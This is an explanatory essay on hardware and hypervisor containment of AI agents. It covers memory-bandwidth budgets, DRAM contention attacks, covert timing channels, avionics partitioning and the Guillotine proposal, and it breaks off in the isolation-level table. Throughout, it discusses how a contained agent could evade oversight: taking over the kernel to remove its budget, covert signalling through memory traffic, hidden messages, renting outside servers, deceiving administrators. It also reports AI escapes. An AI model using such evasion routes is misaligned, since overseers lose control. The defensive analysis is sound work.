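MemGuard, which Heechul Yun and colleagues published in 2013, is the standard software method for limiting memory traffic. Each core may transfer up to Q bytes in each period of length P, so its average traffic cannot exceed Q/P. *ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two interrupts that enforce this limit. A counter in the processor tracks the core's memory transactions, and when the count reaches the budget, an interrupt stalls the core. At the end of the period, a timer interrupt resets the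 counter and lets the core continue.

The budgets can be very small. In their 2026 experiments on a simulated four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues protected a program on one core by limiting the other three to 53 MB per second between them, with a period of 1 millisecond. That gives

53,000,000 bytes per second × 0.001 seconds = 53,000 bytes,

or about 830 cache lines per period. They chose the figure by trying different budgets until the protected program lost less than 10% of its speed in the worst case. A single bank of the simulated memory can deliver 53 kB in about 42 microseconds, so a program that hammers one bank spends its allowance almost at once and then waits for the remaining 958.

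Nothing restrains it during those 42 microseconds. Zuepke and colleagues consider such bursts a weakness of MemGuard, but shorter periods add interrupts and therefore overhead. One alternative, MemPol, uses a separate processor that checks the counters every few microseconds and halts cores that have exceeded their budgets, although a core can overshoot between checks. Zuepke and colleagues' design uses tracing circuits that Arm includes in its processors for debugging. It has periods of at most 32.7 microseconds on a 2 GHz core and reacts immediately. However, manufacturers typically disable access to these circuits in finished products, because that access can bypass the protections of the kernel or hypervisor. Anyone using this design to contain an AI system would have to make sure that the system could not escape through the same circuits.

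Software budgets also greatly slow the programs they restrain. An earlier study, which Sullivan and colleagues cite in their work on cache banks, applied the MemGuard method to cache traffic. To keep the protected program's slowdown to 10%, it had to slow the restrained programs by a factor of up to 300. For main memory, Bechtel and Yun reduced the slowdown of restrained programs by setting separate budgets for reads and writes. They set a low limit on writes, because writes fill the write-back buffer, and a high limit on reads, because most programs' speed depends more on reads.

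MemGuard is a Linux kernel module, so an agent that took over the kernel could remove its own budget. Other researchers have built versions into hypervisors, which would be the natural place on a partitioned machine.

Recent processors can also limit memory traffic in hardware. Intel does this through its Resource Director Technology (RDT). Arm's MPAM specification includes minimum and maximum bandwidths, and RISC-V has a similar specification called CBQRI. Sullivan and colleagues report that the Arm and RISC-V mechanisms are still in the early stages of adoption. Intel's is widely available, but Intel has not documented precisely what its preset throttling levels mean, and their meaning has changed between processor generations. An auditor could confirm that a core is set to "10%" without knowing how many bytes per second that allows.

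### A separate budget for each bank

A regulator that counts only total accesses must set its limit for the worst case, in which they all go to the same bank. Suppose that a cache has two banks, and that more than five accesses to either bank in one period would disturb the protected program. The regulator must then stop the other programs after five accesses in total, whereas one that counts each bank separately can allow five accesses to each. Sullivan and colleagues used this example to explain their per-bank cache regulator, under which restrained programs ran up to 3.66 times faster than under a single total limit.

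Budgeting each bank separately gains more in DRAM than in a cache, because DRAM has many more banks. The 2026 design applies the budget of 53 MB per second to each of eight DRAM banks. The table compares this with applying the same budget to the total.

| | One total budget | One budget per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Most traffic allowed | 53 MB/s | 424 MB/s |
| Protected program's running time, hostile writes to one bank | 1.1× | 1.1× |
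| Protected program's running time, hostile writes to all banks | 1.03× | 1.13× |
| Average speed of ordinary restrained programs | 1× | 5.74× |

The protected program slows down a little more when hostile traffic covers all the banks, because its traffic and the hostile traffic still meet outside the banks. In exchange, ordinary programs run almost six times faster. The circuit adds less than 0.5% to the chip's area and lowers its maximum clock speed by 3%.

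Even the improved budget would slow an AI agent considerably. Filling the agent's 48 GB on the example server once would take 15 minutes at 53 MB per second and nearly two minutes at 424 MB per second. A real server would need its own figures, but a fixed budget would still slow the agent on the 29 days when payroll is idle.

Operators cannot yet buy hardware that controls traffic to individual DRAM banks, because none of the Intel, Arm or RISC-V standards includes this feature. Sullivan and colleagues suggest an easy change: manufacturers could keep the existing setting but apply its value to each bank instead of to the total. Manufacturers would have to document this clearly, since the same value could then set very different limits on two machines.

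### Severe interference from little traffic

The earlier DRAM experiments left some doubt about whether their results applied to servers, because they used mostly small boards and the interfering programs needed special privileges or prior knowledge of how the machine assigns addresses to banks. *SBA* (Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program with no privileges and no prior knowledge of that assignment could concentrate its writes on one bank of a current Intel or AMD machine.

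One of the victim programs was a language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, running on an AMD server. Alone, it finished its task in 90 seconds. With interfering programs on three other cores, it took seven hours. The stage that generates the output slowed down the most, from 21 seconds to about six hours, a factor of 1,013. Together, the interfering programs used less than 1 GB per second of memory bandwidth, on a machine with a peak of 460 GB per second. When the interfering programs spread their traffic over all the banks, the model slowed down only slightly.

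Mamandipoor and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Run, a public service that runs customers' containers. They used their own containers as both victim and attacker, checked that the two were on the same physical machine, and stopped each run after 60 seconds to limit the disruption to other customers. In six runs, the victim slowed by a factor of 154 to 615.

The slowdown spreads because the queues are shared. The overloaded bank can complete only one row change at a time, so writes pile up in the memory controller. To make room, the controller has to send long batches of writes while reads to every bank wait. Once the write queue is full, requests back up into the table the processor uses to track outstanding memory operations. On an Intel server, the average time a request spent in this table rose from about 220 cycles to 33,800. At that point, even requests for data already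 in the cache stall. Giving each system its own DRAM banks, as other researchers have proposed, would probably not be enough by itself.

Intel's bandwidth control failed to protect the language model even at its strictest setting. AMD's control, which accepts limits in bytes, succeeded at 128 and 256 MB per second but not at 512. So a budget on total traffic can work, but only if it is low enough to be safe when all the traffic goes to one bank, which on this server meant less than 0.1% of peak bandwidth. Mamandipoor and colleagues also found no way to tell which core was causing the contention on AMD machines, so an operator would also have to restrict programs that weren't causing it.

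A system could stay within a looser budget and still slow the victim almost to a halt. An auditor comparing the traffic log with the limit would find nothing wrong, because the log would count bytes, and the harm depends on how long those bytes keep a bank and the queues behind it busy. An operator who worries only about accidents might accept the looser budget, since ordinary programs usually spread their requests more evenly, but containment has to hold against a system that picks the worst pattern.

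Mamandipoor and colleagues' own defence, IQ-MemGuard, extends MemGuard by directly measuring how full the write queue is and how long requests take. When either figure passes a threshold, it cuts the budgets of the cores that are writing most. When those budgets were cut to 32 MB per second, the language model ran only 8% slower than it did alone. At 256 MB per second, it took about twice as long as it did alone. The method can still misidentify the core responsible when several are writing heavily, and it needs counters that the researchers could not find on AMD processors.

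### Timing channels and time protection

Contention also carries information between partitions, sometimes unintentionally. The agent in the earlier example signals deliberately, by alternating between heavy and light memory traffic. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this kind of covert channel, where the sender cooperates, from a side channel, where an attacker extracts secrets from a victim's normal activity.

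A budget for memory traffic, like any upper limit, leaves the covert channel open. The 53 MB budget allows a slowdown of up to 10%, which a receiver could plausibly detect. If the receiver could detect it in every 1-millisecond period, the channel would carry 1,000 bits per second.

Ge and colleagues, who work on the seL4 microkernel, proposed a stricter defence. Time protection aims to make a program's speed independent of what other programs have done. It has three main parts:

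- **Partition** whatever the system can divide. This includes the large caches, through colouring, and also the kernel, so that each security domain (a group of programs the system must keep apart from others) has its own copy.
- **Flush** whatever it cannot divide. When a core passes from one domain to another, the kernel clears the core's small caches and the records that help it predict what a program will do next.
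- **Pad** the switch to a fixed length. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so without padding the length of the switch would itself be a signal.

The separate kernel copies are necessary because programs can send messages through the kernel's use of the cache. Ge and colleagues demonstrated this with two programs whose memory had different colours. The sender made different kinds of requests to the kernel, and the receiver observed their effect on the cache. This channel carried 395 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under a second. Time protection reduced the measured rate to about 0.3 bits per second, which Ge and colleagues regard as closed or negligible. If all of that were real leakage and not measurement noise, the key could still be sent in about 14 minutes.

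The measured overhead is low. On an Intel processor, a protected switch between domains took 30 microseconds, compared with less than one for an unprotected switch and 271 for a switch that cleared every cache. With switches every 10 milliseconds, padding slowed programs by about 0.7% on the Intel machine and 0.2% to 0.4% on an Arm one. Giving a program only half the cache slowed most benchmarks by less than 2%, although one slowed by 6.5%. Some programs that shared the machine with a hostile program ran faster with the protection than without it, because the hostile program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

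One channel on the Intel machine still leaked about 0.05 bits per transmission, most of which disappeared when Ge and colleagues turned off a prefetcher. The underlying cause is that processors lack instructions for clearing all their hidden state. *Time Protection*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 group, states that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. The group has therefore worked with ETH Zurich on a RISC-V processor. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a new instruction, fence.t, that clears everything on the core and waits until a fixed time. The processor also has a last-level cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes.

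A mathematical proof would give an auditor much more assurance than measurements, which cannot rule out a leak. seL4 already has a proof that programs cannot pass information through stored data. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) described how to extend this proof to timing, but that work was still unfinished in September 2026. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection* that the original plan would have broken more than 685 steps in the existing proofs, and the group had to change its approach.

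The low measured overheads also leave out the largest one, which is the time lost when domains cannot run simultaneously. Ge and colleagues did not try to close the channel through the memory bus, which they thought was probably impossible with current hardware. They considered Intel's bandwidth limits too approximate to stop a covert channel. To confine a program that is trying to leak data, their design therefore lets only one domain run at a time, on however many cores. On the example server, the agent and payroll would have to take turns on the whole machine. Payroll's turns would go unused for most of the month, because giving them to the agent would reveal that payroll was idle.

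## Aircraft computers, with fixed time slots that regulators check

Giving each program the whole machine for a fixed time slot wastes much of the machine's capacity. Aircraft manufacturers accept the waste because fixed slots make each program's timing predictable, and regulators must approve that timing before an aircraft can enter service. Aviation therefore has long experience of auditing fixed budgets, although its programs are very different from AI agents.

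### Why airliners moved to shared computers

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle that controls engine power, and the flight management system that handles the route. Because these systems shared very little, a fault in one rarely spread to another. But Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), noted that a large airliner could have up to 50 processors among its major functions. Each system needed its own space, power, cooling and maintenance, and the critical ones needed several copies in case of hardware failure. Even so, one faulty processor could prevent take-off, because a processor from another function could not replace it.

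The separation also made aircraft harder to control. Engine power and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled power and the autopilot controlled pitch. In turbulence, each system could keep disrupting the other.

Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on a shared computer, so a faulty program can monopolize the processor, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to another program's equipment. Rushby cites the Phobos 1 spacecraft, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

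Certification gave manufacturers another reason to want strong partitions. Regulators require more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious. The scale runs from level A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. If a level D program could disturb a level A program on the same computer, the manufacturer would have to develop and check both to level A. Partitioning avoids this expense if the partitioning software itself meets level A.

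Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning, under which a shared computer should contain faults as well as a system where each partition has its own processor and devices, with dedicated lines for communication. A simpler version, for programs that don't communicate, requires that software in one partition have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. A manufacturer whose computer meets this standard can test the autopilot while the other partitions are empty, and expect it to run the same way when they are full.

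Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, had already expressed a similar comparison mathematically for NASA. The starting point was a definition from computer security called noninterference. Let w be a sequence of instructions from several programs, including u and v. Then u does not interfere with v if

what v can see after w = what v can see after w without u's instructions.

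This is too strict for aircraft, where the flight management system is supposed to send data to the autopilot. Di Vito's model therefore compares the shared computer with an imaginary set of separate computers that run the same programs. The shared computer fails the test if its programs can produce any result that the separate computers could not. Di Vito applied the model to three simplified designs and used proof-checking software to verify the results. The model covers memory and devices but not time, so it cannot show that a program can run when it needs to.

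### A 100-millisecond schedule

ARINC 653 is an industry standard from the 1990s for the interface between aircraft programs and the partitioned operating systems that run them. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (Zaeske, Siegl et al., 2026) describes its two levels of scheduling. Designers assign each partition fixed windows of time in advance. Within its window, a partition can run several tasks and switch between them based on priority and deadline.

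Suppose a single-core computer has to run three programs. The designers choose a schedule that repeats every 100 milliseconds, a period called the major frame.

| Time in each frame | Program | Length of slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | Autopilot | 40 ms |
| 40–70 ms | Flight management | 30 ms |
| 70–90 ms | Weather radar | 20 ms |
| 90–100 ms | None (spare) | 10 ms |

The autopilot runs again from 100 to 140 ms, from 200 to 240 ms, and so on. If it had to run 20 times a second instead of 10, the designers could give it two 20 ms slots in each frame.

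The Xen hypervisor includes a scheduler of this kind, which Mignerey and colleagues analysed. Xen adds up the lengths of the slots before it accepts a schedule. These three slots total 90 ms, so they fit. If an engineer added a fourth program with a 15 ms slot, the total would be 105 ms and Xen would reject the schedule.

Once the schedule is running, no program can run in another's slot. If the autopilot finishes after 25 ms, the core sits idle for the remaining 15 ms, even if the flight management program has work to do. A message for flight management that arrives at 71 ms, just after its slot has ended, has to wait 69 ms for the next one.

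The same rigidity protects the other programs when one overruns. Suppose that a bug sends the flight management program into an endless loop at 55 ms:

1. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has already set a timer for 70 ms, when the slot ends.
2. At 70 ms, the timer interrupts the loop and returns control to the kernel.
3. The kernel saves the state of the flight management program, loads that of the radar program and switches to the radar's memory. The radar starts on time.
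4. The operating system's health monitor can respond to the fault, for example by restarting the flight management partition.
5. The autopilot starts at 100 ms, as usual.

If the flight management program fails, the crew may lose it for a while, but the autopilot and the radar keep their full time slots. This depends on the faulty program being unable to access the timer that enforces the slots. Rushby describes a failure on the Magellan spacecraft in which a program got stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer, the device meant to catch such loops.

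Stopping a program may leave a shared device it was using in an unusable state. Rushby's solution is to give each shared device a partition that manages it and limits how many requests it accepts from each of the other partitions. Programs that send requests must continue without waiting for a reply, so that a faulty partition can't delay them. Networks need similar protection from a computer that transmits constantly. A separate component with its own clock and copy of the schedule can block any transmission outside that computer's turn.

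Programs can also lose smaller amounts of time. When a device sends an interrupt for one program during another's slot, even recording the interrupt for later uses some of the running program's time. Strict designs therefore block such interrupts until the right slot begins, or have programs check their devices themselves. Xen is less strict because urgent maintenance work in the hypervisor can cut into a slot.

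ARINC 653 fixes a program's memory as well as its time. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* that the standard has no service through which a program could request more memory. They built a mathematical model of all 57 services in the main part of the standard and found three errors and three places where the specification was incomplete. Aircraft operating systems based on the standard were already in wide use. An auditor who checks a product only against a standard can miss mistakes in the standard itself.

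Compliance with ARINC 653 also does not guarantee that an operating system enforces its partitions robustly, according to a warning that Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, quotes.

### How the worst case sets the slot

The timer protects other programs from an overrun, but an autopilot that runs out of time is still dangerous. Engineers therefore make each slot at least as long as the program's worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on any input it is meant to accept.

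For the flight management program, the calculation might go like this. The program checks every waypoint on a route, a route has at most 500 waypoints, each check takes at most 40 microseconds, and everything else takes at most 5 ms. The worst case is then

500 × 0.04 ms + 5 ms = 25 ms,

and a 30 ms slot leaves a margin of 5 ms. Each figure needs a justification. The program has to refuse a route with 501 waypoints, and 40 microseconds has to be enough even when none of the data is in the cache. If the program contained a loop with no limit on its repetitions, the calculation would be impossible.

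Designing for the worst case can waste a lot of processor time because the worst case may be far from the average. Rushby reported that hardware optimizations commonly made worst-case timings twice as long as average ones. If all three programs used half of their slots on average, the core would be idle for 55 of every 100 ms, including the spare time.

On a multicore processor, a program's worst-case running time also depends on the programs running on other cores. If memory contention doubled the flight management program's running time from 25 ms to 50 ms, the program would no longer fit in its slot. ARINC 653 slots can't prevent this by themselves, because a slot on one core doesn't stop programs on other cores from using the same memory.

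### The evidence that regulators ask for

Regulators responded to this problem with separate guidance for multicore processors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed in the US with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* describes the two as substantially identical. The FAA version applies when a processor has at least two active cores and the hardware or any of its programs is at level A, B or C.

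At levels A and B, the FAA asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, for:

- plans that identify the exact processor, the number of active cores, the software, and any features that can change the system's behaviour while it runs
- a record of the settings that the system needs to meet its timing requirements, such as which cores are active, how fast they run and how they share the cache
- an analysis of the interference channels that could affect the software, and verification that the chosen remedies work
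- verification that total demand does not exceed the processor's resources in the worst case, with all the software running
- verification that every program works correctly and has enough time to finish
- a way to detect failures in the processor and keep their effects inside the equipment, possibly with an independent "safety net"
- a summary of how the applicant met each objective.

An interference channel is any property of the platform, such as a shared cache, through which programs can interfere with each other. The FAA sets no maximum slowdown. Applicants may leave a channel open if it can't affect the programs in the final configuration. At level C, they don't have to verify total demand or failure handling, and in some cases they can test programs together instead of analyzing interference.

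The evidence needed for worst-case execution times depends on the partitioning. An applicant who has verified "robust partitioning" of both resources and time can determine each program's worst case separately. Without it, the applicant can do this only for programs protected from interference in some other way. For the rest, the applicant has to work out the worst case by analysis and confirm it by testing the real processor with all the software running. Simulations are less convincing because they may not reproduce the chip's internal mechanisms, which are proprietary.

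The FAA defines robust time partitioning to mean that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time on its cores, whether the other cores are idle or busy. In practice, this also requires some isolation, because a program that others slow down too much will need more time than it has. Slowdowns that fit within the slot's margin are still acceptable, however, and another program could use them as a covert channel.

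The FAA and EASA do this checking when a manufacturer seeks approval for a piece of equipment or for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. The multicore guidance adds to the general standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, which Europe calls ED-12C. The applicant does the testing and is responsible for overseeing its suppliers, while the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. Neither multicore document is binding in itself. EASA, for instance, lets an applicant use another method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it for that product.

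The results apply to one configuration. An applicant who later activates another core, or adds a program at level A, B or C, should reassess whether and how the guidance applies. The FAA guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores while running, but an applicant may be able to justify switching between several fixed configurations, each qualified in advance.

### How much of this would work for AI

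An auditor could check a similar schedule on the example server described earlier. The agent might have the whole machine for 75 ms of every 100 ms and payroll for the other 25 ms, which matches their original split of six cores to two. The timer would stop the agent at the end of its turn, whatever the agent was doing.

Nobody can calculate a worst-case execution time for the agent, because it decides how much work to do. This matters less for containment than for an aircraft program, whose designers need a worst case to guarantee that it will finish. Containment requires only that the agent stop on time and that payroll have enough time of its own. The agent can resume its calculation in the next frame, although its operator can't promise when the report will be ready. The missing worst case would be a much bigger problem if the AI system were steering a vehicle, because a late answer could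 cause a crash.

The gap also matters more if the agent and payroll run at the same time on separate cores. To show that total demand fits within the machine's resources, the operator needs an upper limit on the agent's memory traffic. Engineers can estimate that limit for an aircraft program by studying the code and measuring what it does, but for an agent the operator would have to enforce a limit, and set it for the most harmful pattern of traffic.

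The FAA's method assumes that all the software is already installed when the applicant tests the final configuration, but a coding agent writes and installs new programs as it works. The operator therefore can't dismiss an interference channel just because no installed program uses it.

Aircraft partitioning is also designed for a different threat. Rushby explains that it protects programs from faulty neighbours but relies on healthy programs to protect themselves, whereas computer security assumes that any component may be untrustworthy. For example, two aircraft programs that always start afresh in their slots can share scratch memory, as long as neither relies on what it finds there. An agent trying to smuggle out data could easily leave a message in that memory.

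Fixed time slots close one of the simplest covert channels. On an ordinary computer, a program can signal to the next one by choosing whether to give up the processor early. Under a fixed schedule, the next program starts at the same time either way.

The FAA allows several prepared configurations, and the operator could handle varying demand in a similar way by having two schedules audited, one for ordinary days and one for payday that gives payroll 75 ms of every frame. This would waste less time than a single schedule, and the auditor would still have only two schedules to check. The agent would be able to tell from the switch that it was payday, but that may be an acceptable leak.

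Guidance for machine learning in aviation is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the framework covers systems that learn from data, including AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works together with them (level 2). An agent that works for hours without human involvement fits neither level. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

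The FAA's multicore guidance makes no general exception for machine learning, so a neural network at level A or B on a multicore processor would need evidence that it finishes in time, like any other program. Such evidence is realistic for a network that performs the same number of operations on every camera image. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, with no natural limit on the length, so its developers would have to set a maximum and show that an answer cut off there is still safe. The FAA does exempt interactions between cores that act only as graphics processors or co-processors, each under another core's control. Neural networks often run on graphics processors, so some of the contention that matters most for AI could fall outside the guidance.

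## The Guillotine proposal for a hypervisor around dangerous AI models

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes partitioned hardware to contain an AI model that is powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival and might be trying to escape. Aircraft engineers also partition computers, but they do so because a program might malfunction. In *Guillotine*, the model and its supervisor would have separate processor cores and memory. Every request the model made to a device would pass through the supervisor, and as a last resort the operator could cut the cables or flood the data centre.

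The three computer scientists, from Harvard and Princeton, presented the idea at a workshop on operating systems. They did not build a prototype or measure anything, so their case for Guillotine is based only on reasoning about how the hardware would behave.

### The threat model

Mickens and colleagues consider a trained model already in use, which takes in questions and data and sends out answers or commands. The model may be malicious or only faulty. They worry most that it could study its sandbox until it finds a weakness, or repeatedly rewrite itself to become more intelligent.

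The operator has to trust the hypervisor software, the custom chips, the physical switches and a "misbehaviour detector" that decides whether the model is doing something dangerous. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and only sketch how one might work. They only partly trust the human administrators, because a clever model might deceive some of them.

This leaves out training, when some recent failures happened, including the September 2026 escape at OpenAI. An earlier breach, in which an agent built on OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company could run that kind of test on Guillotine hardware. Training would be harder to run there, because it usually uses many linked machines, and a Guillotine hypervisor refuses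 connections from other Guillotine hypervisors.

### Separate cores for the model and its supervisor

Under Jailhouse or Bao, the hypervisor runs on the same cores as its guests. Both leave traces in a core's caches and branch predictors, the circuits that guess which instruction comes next. A hostile guest can sometimes use these traces to work out what the hypervisor has been doing. Ordinary hypervisors also contain a lot of code to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after trials with an OpenAI model, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

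Guillotine has two kinds of core. After start-up, model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own caches and main memory. No wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor cores have private wires leading the other way. Through these, a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, then read or change its registers and memory
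- set watchpoints on particular pieces of the model's code or memory
- run the model one instruction at a time
- clear the core's caches and other hidden state, where the model might leave messages for itself
- restrict which parts of memory the model can run as programs
- switch the core off.

On the example server, the model might get six cores and 48 GB, and the hypervisor two cores and 16 GB. Payroll would have to move to another machine, since the hypervisor's cores run nothing else.

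The separation lets Mickens and colleagues drop much of what a normal hypervisor does. Their hypervisor needs no second stage of address translation to protect its own memory, because a model core has no physical path to that memory. It needs no scheduler, because the model keeps its cores and organizes its own work on them. The model also handles its own timers and errors. These omissions could make the hypervisor small enough to be proved correct mathematically, as seL4 was. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, a commentary from a company that sells hypervisors, calls this simplification the paper's most valuable idea.

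However, it seems to work only with one model per machine. Two models sharing the same model cores and memory would have to be isolated from each other, which would bring back the translation tables and perhaps the scheduler.

Separate caches also close many of the timing channels between the model and the hypervisor, but the model can still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer a request. That delay may reveal how busy the hypervisor is unless it makes every reply take the same amount of time.

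### The ban on new programs

A computer's page tables record which pages of memory hold data and which hold instructions that the processor may run. Before the model starts, a hypervisor core sets which pages are executable and locks that setting. The model then can't change those pages or make others executable. Apple protects the core of its operating systems in a similar way. Mickens and colleagues want the lock to stop a model from improving itself by injecting new code. They also mention protecting the pages that hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

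The lock would stop a coding agent from running a C program it had written and compiled, because the compiled code would be in a data page and the processor would not run it. Just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions as the programs run, would fail for the same reason. Many web browsers and AI libraries depend on these compilers.

Yet the lock would not stop every new program. If the operator loads a Python interpreter at the start, the agent can write and run any Python script, because the processor runs the interpreter and the script is only data. The operator could leave out interpreters too, but the agent would then be of little use for programming. Or the agent could send its programs through a port to another machine, which would then have to contain them.

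Guillotine's protection for weights also has a gap. Companies usually keep a large model's weights in GPU memory, and in Guillotine the GPUs are separate devices. Locking a model core's page tables doesn't protect GPU memory, so the hypervisor would have to recognize and refuse any request that would change the weights there.

### A database request through a port

A port is a permission to use one particular device. Suppose the model is writing a report and needs November's sales figures from a database on another computer. The request would go roughly like this:

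1. The hypervisor has already granted the model a port for the network card. The port corresponds to an address in a region of memory that both the model and the hypervisor can reach.
2. The model writes its query into the shared region and then writes to the port's address, which sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core's interrupt controller lets the interrupt through, unless the model has been sending them too fast.
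4. The hypervisor core reads the query, logs it and decides whether it is reasonable. The misbehaviour detector can examine it too.
5. The hypervisor core opens an encrypted connection to the database. An AI regulator has signed its certificate, which identifies it as a Guillotine hypervisor, so the database can treat the request with suspicion.
6. When the figures arrive, the hypervisor core logs them, puts them in the shared region and sends an interrupt to the model core.
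7. The model reads the figures.

Jailhouse and Bao give a guest direct control of its devices, because this is faster and keeps the hypervisor small. Mickens and colleagues let a model use devices only through the hypervisor, so that the hypervisor can monitor every exchange. The model is cut off from all networks only after the operator withdraws its ports, although the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as "air-gapped".

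The limit in step 3 prevents a model from sending so many interrupts that a hypervisor core does nothing but respond to them. It does not limit the amount of data, since one interrupt can signal a whole queue of network messages. To enforce a budget of 10 MB a day, an operator would have to program the hypervisor to count bytes.

The certificate in step 5 helps only if the other computer checks it. In TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections, a client sends its certificate only when the server requests one, and most public websites do not.

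### Fixed limits and observation

Guillotine puts hard limits on the model's cores, memory and the devices it can reach. An auditor could check the core and memory limits against the hardware, and the device limits against the hypervisor's list of ports. The hypervisor can record what the model sends through a permitted port, but only the detector or a person can judge whether it is harmful.

Stopping the payroll fraud depends on that judgement. If the model has a port for email, the hypervisor logs the message to the payroll manager and sends it on, unless the detector flags it as not written by the employee. Edera raises the same objection about agents that manage servers or publish code.

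Mickens and colleagues suggest several kinds of detector. One would screen the model's inputs and outputs. Another would pause the model mid-computation, inspect its internal activity, and alter that activity or stop the answer. They accept that the best method differs from model to model. Edera considers this a serious weakness in a general containment system.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) measured how much a detector adds in a comparable design, an experimental operating system that routes an agent's tool calls through a series of checks in the kernel. Simple checks, such as permissions, rate limits and searches for suspicious phrases, took about 11 microseconds per call. Having a small language model judge whether the call was dangerous took 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. On a test set of 37 dangerous and 64 harmless requests, the full system had an F1 score of 0.789. (F1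 combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Without the language model, the score fell to 0.357. The checks fast enough for a hypervisor to apply easily to every request were therefore poor at recognizing danger, and the system still made mistakes when the language model was included.

A reliable log is useful even when the detector fails, because investigators can use it to find out what happened. Airlock, a system by Abdollahi and colleagues, goes further than Guillotine in protecting its log. It can hold each new encrypted web connection until an outside ledger has stored a record of it, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, even after taking over the supervisor. The wait added 3.8 seconds to an average agent task.

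### The cost of sending GPU work through a supervisor

GPUs do most of the computation in a modern AI model, while ordinary cores distribute requests and move data. In Guillotine, a GPU is a device behind a port, like a disk or a network card. The six model cores on the example server would spend much of their time sending requests to hypervisor cores, which would pass the work to the GPU.

Mickens and colleagues give no estimate of the delay, but a rough calculation shows how it could add up. Suppose that generating one token takes 500 separate GPU operations, and that each requires a round trip of 10 microseconds between a model core and a hypervisor core. The added time is

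500 × 10 microseconds = 5 milliseconds per token.

A model that would otherwise produce 50 tokens per second would slow to 40. The 10 microseconds is realistic for the signals alone, since Abdollahi and colleagues measured 9.9 microseconds for a signal and a reply between two isolated virtual machines on a small development board. Checking each operation would take extra time. The model could avoid almost all of the delay by bundling all 500 operations into one request, but the hypervisor would then have to check a whole GPU program at once, which is much harder.

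Airlock is the closest thing to a working version of the port idea, because all the agent's file and network requests pass through the second virtual machine. Data moved 51–70% more slowly this way than between two programs in the same virtual machine. But a set of 12 agent tasks took only 7% longer on average, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a language model on OpenAI's servers. This small overall slowdown is encouraging for agents that call a model elsewhere, but it is little help in predicting the slowdown under Guillotine, where the model itself is inside and all its GPU traffic has to go through the supervisor.

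Other researchers have proposed putting the controls in or next to the GPU. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that would restrict a running GPU's internal memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the shared cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed at which a language model read its input by 80%, with almost no effect on the speed at which it wrote. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing, with almost no effect on reading. The circuits would be cheap, and software could not access them. Like Guillotine, they depend on some other system to detect misbehaviour and trigger them.

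*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate trusted processor attached to an AI chip inside a secure enclosure. The processor's main purpose is to let developers prove how they use their chips without revealing trade secrets.

### Computers outside the sandbox

A fixed allocation of cores and memory would hold back a model that is trying to improve itself, because training a better version takes an enormous amount of computation. This works only while the model can't use other computers. With a network port and some money, it could rent cloud servers, which the limits on its own machine would not affect.

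Mickens and colleagues address part of this problem by designing their hypervisors not to connect to each other, so that contained models can't cooperate on improving themselves. But two models could still exchange messages through an ordinary server that both are allowed to reach. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict each port to a short list of destinations that don't pass messages on or run programs for the model.

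If copies of a model started running elsewhere, the rest of the design would not affect them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. Finding copies spread across consumer computers or a network of hacked machines could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

### Six levels of isolation

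When the detector raises an alarm, the control console, a computer with its own wires to the hypervisor cores, moves the model to a stricter level of isolation. There are six levels:

| Level | What happens | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports, and the hypervisor monitors them | – |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | A vote |
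| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports but keeps its power, so that the hypervisor can examine it | A vote |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | A vote, then reconnection |
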